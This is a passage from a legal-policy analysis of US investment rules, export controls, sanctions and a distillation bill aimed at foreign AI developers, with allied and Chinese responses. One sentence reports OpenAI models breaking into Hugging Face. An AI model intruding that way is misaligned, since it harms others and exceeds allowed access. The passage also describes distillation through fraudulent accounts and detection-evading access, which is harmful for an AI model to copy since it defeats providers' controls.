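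The wrapper argument is serious, but Manus's use of other companies' models is not enough to establish it. The rule's definition of an AI system includes software that runs on a model, whoever trained it. The exemption for fine-tuning did not cover Manus either, because it sold its agent to the public. It is unclear whose compute counts. Manus was almost certainly above 10^23 operations if the training of the underlying models counts towards the agent, but it may have been far below that if only its own fine-tuning counts. Treasury has more reason to count only the company's own training, because that is the only training American money paid for, but an investor could then fund a very capable agent without telling anyone.

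The argument about location is weaker. A Cayman company is still connected to China if its managers run it from Beijing or if Chinese citizens own half of it. Benchmark's lawyers may have had good answers on both points, but the place of incorporation and the location of the servers are not among them.

In summer 2025 Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes this as a way around the US investment restrictions. The move could not have changed the status of Benchmark's original investment, because the rule depends on what the company was when the investor bought in. It could help later investors, since the headquarters was no longer in China, but the founders' shares would still count as Chinese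 as long as the founders remained Chinese citizens without US permanent residency.

Rhodium Group writes that Treasury "struggled" to justify its review after the move, but the Semafor article it cites predates the move and describes an inquiry that Benchmark had not yet answered. Treasury does not appear to have announced an outcome, so the case does not establish whether moving to Singapore works, though it does show that well-advised investors were willing to rely on the present rule's ambiguities.

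Meta bought the company in December 2025, and the Chinese government later ordered the purchase undone. The US rule restricted a full takeover less than a minority stake, because it exempts an American buyer who acquires everything Chinese persons own in a company, provided the rule no longer covers the company afterwards.

### Case D

The laboratory in case D has a Chinese owner, so the rule can cover it even though it is in Singapore. Suppose its first model has 20 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the model has no military or surveillance purpose, the American investor can buy shares but must notify Treasury.

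Two years later the laboratory finishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations and asks the investor for more money. The present rule would prohibit the investor from buying more shares. The investor could keep its existing shares, because holding them is not a new transaction, and the laboratory could have spent the earlier money on the larger model. Treasury can therefore block new funding much more easily than it can undo earlier funding. The proposed rule would prohibit any new investment above the minimum size, regardless of the model's compute.

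If the Chinese owner cut its stake to 45%, and other Chinese persons held less than 5%, the laboratory might fall outside the present rule. The proposal would probably cover the laboratory if the owner could still direct its management.

An American fund that wanted a stake in the Chinese company in case B or case C would face the same tests, even though both companies publish their weights. Americans may invest in the French company in case A, whatever the size of its models, because it has no listed connection to China.

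### How much Chinese developers need American money

The outbound investment rule does not restrict training, publishing or downloading weights. A developer that loses an American investor can train the same model with other funding, and downloading the model is not an investment. The rule can therefore affect a foreign model only if its developer needs American capital, or the help that comes with it, and cannot find a substitute.

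The best-known Chinese developers do not seem to need US capital. DeepSeek built V3 with backing from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its other businesses. Smaller developers have fewer options, but $75 million is not enough to do much in AI research, as the Semafor article remarks about Benchmark's investment. A European fund could also replace an American one unless its own government objected.

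Treasury received about 100 notices in the rule's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. This count is a poor measure of how much Chinese developers depend on American money because it combines AI with chips, gives no amounts, and leaves out investments that the rule prohibited or deterred. American investors were also withdrawing before the rule existed. Sequoia, one of the largest Silicon Valley venture firms, had already cut ties with its Chinese arm after years of criticism. A small number of notices in 2026 could mean that Chinese developers never needed much American money, or that it was no longer available and they had managed without it.

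The stronger argument for the rule is that US investors bring more than money. The executive order behind it refers to "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments". A leading venture firm can introduce a start-up to customers, recruit managers for it and make other investors take it seriously. Those benefits are harder to replace than $75 million. They matter much more to a young company that wants to sell abroad, as Manus did, than to an established laboratory that trains its models in China and releases the weights for free.

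## Blacklisting and sanctioning foreign developers

The US government can act against a foreign developer by name, even if the developer has no American investors and a ban on American investment would therefore do little to it. The Commerce Department can put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what others may send it. The Treasury Department can impose blocking sanctions, which freeze the company's property within US reach and forbid Americans to deal with it. In July 2026, US officials raised the prospect of both after accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying an American model.

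### What a listing restricts

Adding a company to the Entity List usually creates a licence requirement for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS listed seven Southeast Asian companies on these terms in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The requirement covers even office laptops and accounting software that other companies in the same country could buy freely. BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to prove that the company broke any law.

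These restrictions apply to what is sent to the developer. Downloading the developer's published weights transfers a file from the developer, and that file is outside the EAR. However, a source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* thought that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models.

Commerce listed Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai, in January 2025, but the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, recounts that when OpenAI models broke into the American company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2, running it on its own hardware. Hugging Face did not need an export licence to use the model this way.

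A listing matters more to users of the developer's own online service. If an American engineer pastes her employer's unpublished source code into Z.ai's online chat service, she is sending an item subject to the EAR to a listed company, and she may need a licence even if the code is otherwise uncontrolled. Cautious companies may also avoid a listed developer entirely, which is perhaps what the Axios source meant.

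The effect of a listing on the developer is hard to measure. BIS already required licences to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, so a listing mainly extends the licence requirement to ordinary equipment, software and know-how. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 seventeen months after Commerce listed the company.

### Footnotes and affiliates

For some listed companies, BIS adds a footnote that triggers a special direct product rule. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and many of its affiliates, footnote 4 covers companies connected with supercomputers and advanced chips, and footnote 5 covers certain companies in Chinese chipmaking. For example, a modest networking chip made in Taiwan on machines derived from American technology may be outside the EAR if a Brazilian bank buys it, but subject to them if a footnoted company does. Under footnotes 1 and 4, the chip may also be subject to the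 EAR if someone else buys it to build into equipment that the footnoted company has ordered.

The rules under footnotes 1 and 4 apply to foreign-produced "items", which can include technology. BIS could therefore revive its 2025 argument that a data centre is a plant. If the French company in case A sold its closed weights to a footnote 4 company, BIS might argue that American-derived equipment had produced the weights and that the sale needed a licence. BIS does not seem to have read the footnotes this way, and the argument would have all the weaknesses of the 2025 rule.

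Listings normally apply only to the named company, so a listed parent can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended a listing to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds holdings together, so a laboratory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, even if neither owner controlled it.

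The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027, after which the rule will return unless BIS acts again. On the same day as the BIS extension, China extended the suspension of its own measures by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

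### What blocking sanctions add

Blocking sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires the President to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat. Treasury can then block the property of named foreigners. It automatically treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, and it has not suspended that rule. The comparison of the two tools below assumes that the government has not granted a licence.

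| What an American wants to do | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sell it a laptop | Needs a licence | Forbidden |
| Pay to use its online service | Allowed, but sending it unpublished technology needs a licence | Forbidden |
| Work for it | Allowed, with the same limit on technology | Forbidden |
| Do business with an unlisted subsidiary | Allowed for now | Forbidden if the developer owns at least half |
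| Download its published weights | Allowed | Legally uncertain |

### The listings that Commerce held back

In 2025 the interagency committee that decides listings approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but Commerce did not publish the listings. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), based on a Reuters report, attributes the delay to fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had reportedly tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

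A committee vote has no legal effect on a company's suppliers until Commerce publishes the listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes the outcome as a bureaucratic decision that politicians declined to approve. By June 2026, BIS had gone eight months without adding anyone to the list, the longest gap in more than a decade. American suppliers could keep selling uncontrolled goods to companies without knowing that the committee had already judged those companies to be security risks.

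A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and tried to get advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Those allegations would fit the ordinary grounds for a listing, so the case against the company did not depend mainly on distillation.

### Moonshot and Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Kratsios described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection, but did not explain how the government knew. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations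 will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation amounting to theft (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*).

Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. The dates also make part of the accusation hard to believe. Because of the June export controls, Fable 5 had been available for only about eighteen days when Moonshot announced K3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence as a teacher model.

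Eighteen days could be enough to collect answers and use them in a last round of fine-tuning, but that would not explain a model of that size. Uren reports that Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could account for K3's performance. The government's case would be more plausible if it meant that Moonshot had been distilling earlier Claude models. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of this months before, along with DeepSeek and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax.

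Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia GB300 servers, either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand, and this claim may matter more legally. If someone shipped such servers to a Chinese company without a licence, BIS could punish that as an ordinary export violation without settling any question about distillation. But if Moonshot only rented them in Thailand, it may have acted lawfully, because BIS did not restrict large rentals of this kind until November.

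China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and promised to take all necessary measures against harm to its interests. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it called the US position a double standard.

The complaint about a double standard has American supporters. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, US security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen 2026) argues that Washington cannot consistently hold both positions. The government can distinguish the two cases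 by how a developer gets the text, since reading a public website differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names. But that distinction is based on fraud, so it would not apply to a developer that collected answers openly.

### From threats to narrower measures

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, before the government had acted. According to a New York Times report summarised by The Decoder, senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off for the time being after an outcry from Silicon Valley. In a letter, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and Amazon, had urged the administration not to restrict open-weight models. The administration's August framework for testing new models left restrictions on Chinese ones to separate negotiations, according to Axios'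 *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Commerce had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Anthropic meanwhile relied on technical defences. It said its new measures had cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that such defences might make government action less urgent.

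Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to use models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. A buyer can refuse derivatives without claiming jurisdiction over them, so this ban is much easier to justify in law than an export control on the same files. A bipartisan bill from October would only produce federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

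In November, BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing equipment. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not list Alibaba itself. So the administration has listed part of a Chinese AI group, but because of the hardware it might divert rather than the models it trains.

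### Is a distilled model a direct product?

Punishing Moonshot would not change the status of its weights under US export controls. Under a more ambitious theory, a model trained on an American model's answers is itself a direct product of US technology, so the EAR would apply to its weights wherever they went.

The theory first requires that the foreign developer used some US technology or software. One candidate is the American model, since its weights are subject to the EAR and prompting it is arguably a use of it. But a direct product is the immediate result of the use, which in this case is the model's answer. The developer produces new weights only after collecting many answers, mixing them with other data and running its own training.

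The other candidate is the answers, which training uses directly, so the new weights come closer to being their immediate product. However, most answers aren't technology in the EAR's sense, because a solved algebra problem or a summary of a novel is not information for developing, producing or using an item. Answers containing program code may count as software, but ordinary code is not on the control list. The theory therefore works badly with either candidate, because the answers are mostly uncontrolled and the American model, though clearly within US jurisdiction, is too far removed from the new weights.

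Each direct product rule must also specify the technology it is based on. No current rule covers ordinary model outputs, and none covers the closed weights of American models as such now that BIS has rescinded entry 4E091. BIS could write a new rule, but it would have to specify how much distillation triggers it, since a direct product rule normally sets no minimum. Text written by American models is all over the internet, and almost every new model has trained on some of it, so a rule without a threshold could make nearly every model in the world subject to the EAR.

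BIS did not make this argument in its 2025 rule. Under that rule, distillation mattered only for counting training compute, and BIS based its jurisdiction on the chips.

Finally, the theory fails for published weights unless BIS also narrows its exclusion for published technology. K3 probably counts as published, because its licence restricts some commercial hosting but does not stop people from passing on the file. The theory would be least implausible if a new rule, which does not currently exist, were written for the purpose and applied to a closed model whose developer had deliberately copied an American one on a large scale.

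### Punishing the developer for theft

The government can punish a developer for theft without showing that the resulting model is an American item. BIS could blacklist Moonshot on the grounds that fraudulent access to US models harms national security, though it would need evidence of what Moonshot did.

Distillation may not count as theft under US trade secret law, which forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as misrepresentation, but permits reverse engineering. A developer that questions a model to learn how it behaves can argue that it only studied a product on sale. That argument is much weaker if the developer used false identities to get around a ban on Chinese customers. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks, a pattern hard to mistake for ordinary study. Even then, a court would have to decide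 what secret the model's answers revealed.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law, provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of trade secrets. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the research institute IAPS, recommends that Congress declare that the listed distillers have engaged in such theft, which would help make those sanctions available.

The Just Security essay on regulating Chinese models proposes sending these disputes to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the US market. Moonshot could at least contest the evidence there. But in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Commission's power covers material things, not digital data sent electronically. Unless Congress changes the law, the Commission could probably block a shipment of hard drives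 containing K3 but not a download.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Bill Huizenga introduced as H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026, would create a procedure for identifying and punishing distillers. The original text defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also evade access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries or from coordination between accounts.

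The bill would then require the government to:

- assess within 180 days which foreign entities have carried out such attacks or sold fraudulent accounts to those who do
- publish a list of the attackers
- vote within 210 days on adding certain attackers, account sellers and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.

It would also allow, but not require, the President to impose blocking sanctions under IEEPA. The committee changed the original text to move most of the State Department's duties to Commerce.

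The bill requires a committee vote only on attacks identified after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would vote on attacks officials identified in the following month, and the vote would not cover Moonshot's alleged conduct in 2026. The bill's sanctions power does cover earlier attacks, and BIS can already list Moonshot without the bill.

An "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, whatever their country. A student in Lyon who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against the terms of service, would meet the definition. Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that sanctions should not depend on private contracts that companies can change at will. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants the government to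 publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because the designations may otherwise rest on American companies' claims about their competitors.

Those changes would exclude the student but still cover the cases that worry Congress. They would also make the list more credible abroad, because a government asked to act on it would want to know what the company had done. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the bill's discretionary sanctions, arguing that a President who can withhold punishment can use it to bargain. The unpublished listings of 2025 show the risk that the administration will bargain the punishment away.

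The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, the day before a White House memorandum committed the administration to explore ways to hold distillers accountable. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. The bill does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The bill would not make distilled weights subject to the EAR or forbid Americans to use them.

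### The exemption for informational materials

Sanctions could affect American users of a model more directly, but IEEPA contains an exception. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exception applies regardless of format, and the law's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

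Nobody has tested whether weights qualify. In their favour, the list of examples is open-ended, a CD-ROM can hold software, and researchers download weights partly to study them. The government would answer that every example on the list conveys something to a reader, viewer or listener, while weights make a computer perform tasks. Much the same disagreement arises over whether weights are speech, but a court could settle this one by interpreting a statute, which it may be more willing to do than announce a constitutional right. After *Loper Bright*, it would not have to defer to Treasury's view.

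The closest precedents concern TikTok. In 2020 two federal district courts blocked restrictions that the first Trump administration had imposed on the app under IEEPA, reasoning that a ban would indirectly regulate the videos and other material its users exchanged. That argument is easier to make for a platform full of human communication than for a file of numbers. Treasury also interprets the exemption to cover only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Published weights meet that condition. Paying for online access to a model on Moonshot's own servers would be harder to defend than downloading the file, because the model's answers don't yet exist when the customer pays.

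The exemption restricts only IEEPA, so it does not protect a developer from the Entity List, which rests on the Export Control Reform Act. The Just Security essay on testing suggests that Commerce use its supply-chain powers to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, as it used them in 2024 against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Those powers also derive from IEEPA, so an American host could invoke the exemption.

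### Software that nobody can own

Even if weights are not informational materials, Treasury can block only property in which a foreign person has an interest. That limit was at issue in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), which concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. Treasury had sanctioned it in 2022, mainly because North Korean hackers used it to launder money. The sanctions covered its smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Its developers had permanently given up the ability to alter or remove some of them.

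Six Tornado Cash users sued Treasury, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. It held that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own or control them or exclude anyone from using them. Treasury could not stop the programs from running, so North Korean hackers could keep using them whether or not Americans did. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Published weights resemble those programs in the way that mattered most to the court. Moonshot cannot recall or disable the copies of K3 that other people hold, and an American who runs one on her own computer needs nothing further from the company.

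Treasury has a stronger argument for blocking model weights than it had for Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts. The Tornado Cash developers kept no rights over those contracts, while a developer that attaches a licence to its weights claims some. Treasury defines an interest in property very broadly, so it might argue that each copy of K3 carries Moonshot's intellectual property, though it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, gives away nearly all of the developer's rights and leaves Treasury little to block.

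K3's licence is more vulnerable to sanctions. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American cloud company could not lawfully make that agreement, and it would breach the licence if it offered K3 without one. Treasury could therefore deter the largest American hosts from offering K3, and it would not have to establish that the weights are property. A researcher with a downloaded copy would be in a much better position.

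*Van Loon* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and another court could reject its reasoning or confine it to programs that run without an owner. Treasury could avoid much of the litigation by issuing a general licence that let Americans keep using published weights but forbade payments to the developer. The Just Security essay on H.R. 8283 recommends designing licences and wind-down periods of this kind for companies that have built products on Chinese models.

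### Case D under each tool

The Singapore laboratory in case D trained its model partly on the outputs of a US model. If it had agreed to terms that forbade this, it would have committed a model extraction attack under H.R. 8283's definition, even if it used an account in its own name. Its Chinese parent would make it an entity of concern in any event. If the provider had authorised the training, the bill would not apply.

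If BIS listed the parent while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing would not cover the laboratory. BIS would have to name the laboratory separately, as it named Alibaba's subsidiary in November. If the rule returns in January and the parent owns at least half of the laboratory, the listing would extend to the laboratory automatically. Suppliers would then need licences to provide it with anything subject to the EAR. The American engineers could keep their jobs but could not bring the laboratory unpublished US technology, including a former employer's training methods. The laboratory could still sell copies of its model, because the weights would remain outside the EAR.

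Blocking sanctions on the parent would restrict far more, and would reach the laboratory immediately if the parent owned at least half of it. The engineers would have to resign, the US model provider would have to close the laboratory's account, and the venture investor would need a Treasury licence to sell its shares or collect a dividend.

*Van Loon* would not help the laboratory, because the laboratory keeps its weights closed and can exclude everyone else from them, which makes them much more clearly property than a published model's weights. Treasury cannot seize a file on a server in Singapore, but its blocking power covers property in the possession or control of a US person anywhere in the world. If one of the American engineers held the only administrator password to that server, Treasury could argue that she had to freeze the weights and refuse to return them to her employer.

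## How allied governments and China respond

If Treasury froze the Singapore laboratory's weights and an American engineer locked her employer out of its server, she would be carrying out a US order on Singapore's territory. Singapore's government might reasonably ask what authority the United States has to give such an order. Allied governments have asked the same question about US export controls since the Cold War. They have usually complied under protest or adopted similar controls themselves, but occasionally they have forbidden their companies to obey.

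### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

A state may generally make rules for what happens on its own territory. To regulate conduct elsewhere, it needs a genuine connection to the person, property or conduct. This requirement comes from customary international law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, lists six connections that states traditionally accept:

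- territory, when the conduct happens inside the state
- effects, when conduct abroad has substantial effects inside the state
- active personality, when the state's own citizens or companies act
- passive personality, when the conduct harms the state's citizens
- the protective principle, when conduct abroad threatens the state's security or basic functions, as espionage and counterfeiting do
- universal jurisdiction, for a few crimes such as piracy and genocide.

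Several US tools easily pass this test, because the United States may control what leaves its territory, what its citizens do abroad and where its investors put their money. Dodge therefore accepts the limits on American engineers who help Chinese chipmakers, and the Entity List to the extent that it stops exports from the United States.

The foreign direct product rule is harder to justify because none of the six connections depends on where technology came from. The list is not exhaustive, so the US could argue that American origin is itself a genuine connection, but Dodge finds it unclear whether that is enough.

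### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982, European governments rejected the argument that American origin gives the US authority over technology abroad. To punish the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland, the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment on 22 June to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those whose products were made using American technical data. Several European manufacturers had already signed contracts to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia.

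The European Community, the predecessor of the EU, sent Washington a legal protest in August 1982. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982) argued that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, regardless of who owns its shares. It also stated that "[g]oods and technology do not have any nationality." Congress had forbidden American companies to join foreign boycotts so that other governments could not use those companies for their own foreign policy, and the protest asked for the same treatment for European companies.

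Some governments did more than protest. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several British companies from complying with the US controls. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built for the pipeline. Within days, the Commerce Department cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology.

A Dutch court ruled on a similar conflict in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* on 17 September 1982. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver them because of the US embargo. The court ordered it to deliver, holding that Sensor was Dutch, that the protective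 principle did not cover this embargo, and that selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct effect inside the United States.

The judgment is a limited precedent for AI because the dispute was about Sensor's American parent, not American technology. The Community's protest applies more closely to a French developer that trains on Nvidia chips, but it is only one side's legal argument, and no tribunal settled the question. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, after the US and its allies agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union.

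### National security as a justification

In 1982 the Community could easily reject the protective principle as a justification for the US controls, because the administration had based them on its foreign-policy powers rather than its national-security powers. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, suggests that Washington learned from this. BIS now cites national security whenever it extends a direct product rule. Voetelink concludes that the protective principle can justify these rules in general, including those on advanced chips, but that the US should give better evidence for each one.

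Dodge disagrees that the protective principle covers them. The principle traditionally covers acts aimed at the state itself, such as spying and forging currency. A Korean company that sells chips to a Chinese buyer is just doing business, even if the Chinese army later benefits. Voetelink's argument therefore works best when the product is dangerous and the buyer is likely to misuse it.

*Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, assesses whether direct product rules are lawful by looking at the product each rule covers, the American technology used to make it, and the destination or user. It concludes that rules limited to products with a security risk are probably lawful. The special rules for footnoted companies on the Entity List probably are not, because they can cover robot vacuum cleaners as well as weapons. The comment also argues that Washington weakened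 its claim to be acting in good faith when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for economic concessions from China.

By this standard, the 2025 rule for weights was fairly narrow in the products it covered, since it applied only to very large closed models and BIS explained what it feared they could do. The rule was weaker on destinations, because it covered the whole world and BIS would have presumed denial for most of it. BIS could have defended a ban on sending such a model to a Chinese military laboratory. But to stop a French company from selling the same model to a bank in São Paulo, BIS would have had to argue that the bank might lose the file or pass it on. Any customer might do that, but it is a much less direct threat to the United States.

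The behaviour of other states complicates the legal argument, because customary law depends on what states do and accept. Dodge notes that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the 2022 chip rules. Voetelink had noticed the lack of criticism earlier in 2023 and argued that it does not settle whether a rule is lawful. The governments' silence is weak evidence at best that they accept the rules as lawful, since a government whose companies need American technology has other reasons to keep quiet. It is even weaker evidence about controls on weights, because BIS withdrew the weights rule before any foreign company had to obey it.

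Foreign governments also have no effective court where they can challenge these rules. International law could help a company in an American court, because US judges traditionally read ambiguous statutes so that they do not conflict with international law. *Out of Control* argues that judges should read the Export Control Reform Act this way, because the Act does not give the United States jurisdiction it lacked before. The comment also predicts that such challenges will usually fail, because judges defer heavily to the government on security.

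### Matching controls in return for an exemption

Japan and the Netherlands kept their chipmaking equipment largely out of the US licensing system by restricting its export themselves. They reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. When BIS wrote a direct product rule for foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from both countries and about thirty others, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

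The exemption lets the Dutch government decide whether ASML may ship a machine to China. But the government had to adopt much of the American policy to keep that authority, and BIS can withdraw the exemption. Washington may also change its policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the administration loosened controls on some Nvidia chips while Congress tried to tighten them, and that this made planning difficult for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

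A similar bargain over weights would have to start almost from nothing. At the end of 2025, the control lists of the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea had no entry for model weights as such, and neither did the Wassenaar Arrangement list, on which they are largely based. None of them appears to have added one since. The European Commission's September 2025 update to the EU list added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment, but not weights. Wassenaar is unlikely to be the first to add weights because its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them.

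A model that is not on a control list can still need an export licence in Europe. Under EU law, an exporter must apply for one if the authorities tell it that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A model built to design controlled missile parts might also count as technology for a listed item. A member state can add items to its own list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with lithography machines, so France could control large closed models without waiting for the rest of the EU. Like the EAR, the European lists generally exclude technology and software in the public domain. A deal like the one on chip equipment would therefore not cover published models.

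### Objecting without resisting

The January 2025 rule put ten EU member states on the favoured list and left off the other seventeen. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, describes this as a split between western Europe and much of eastern Europe, although Austria, Portugal, Greece and Luxembourg were also left off.

On the day BIS released the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on chip exports to some member states. They described the EU as an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also objected to his country's exclusion. The Commission's complaint was about chips, which European companies were trying to buy, not model weights.

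The rule for weights would have divided Europe in the same way. A French company could have used the licence exception to send a listed model to a German customer with a secure data centre, but BIS would have presumed denial of a licence to send it to a customer based in Warsaw. EU law lets companies move nearly all dual-use items between member states without a licence, but the Commission did not tell anyone to disobey the American rule.

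The Commission reacted with similar restraint to the June 2026 order, which cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. He said that measures in response "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU then negotiated with the White House over access. The Next Web (2026) found these negotiations more revealing than the order itself, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own.

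Politicians outside government were much harsher. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders joined the calls for European AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because she considered their safeguards inadequate.

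In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The facts support him, since the order covered foreigners everywhere and Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too. But a European company that loses a service it depends on suffers the same harm whether or not the order was aimed at Europe. The law firm HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts with AI suppliers and plan for sudden loss of access.

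### Forbidding compliance

The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses those laws cause them. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm its own interests or the EU's.

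The annex to the EU blocking statute lists US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Control Reform Act or the EAR, so the statute does not stop a European company from obeying a US order about chips or weights. The Commission could add both to the annex by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

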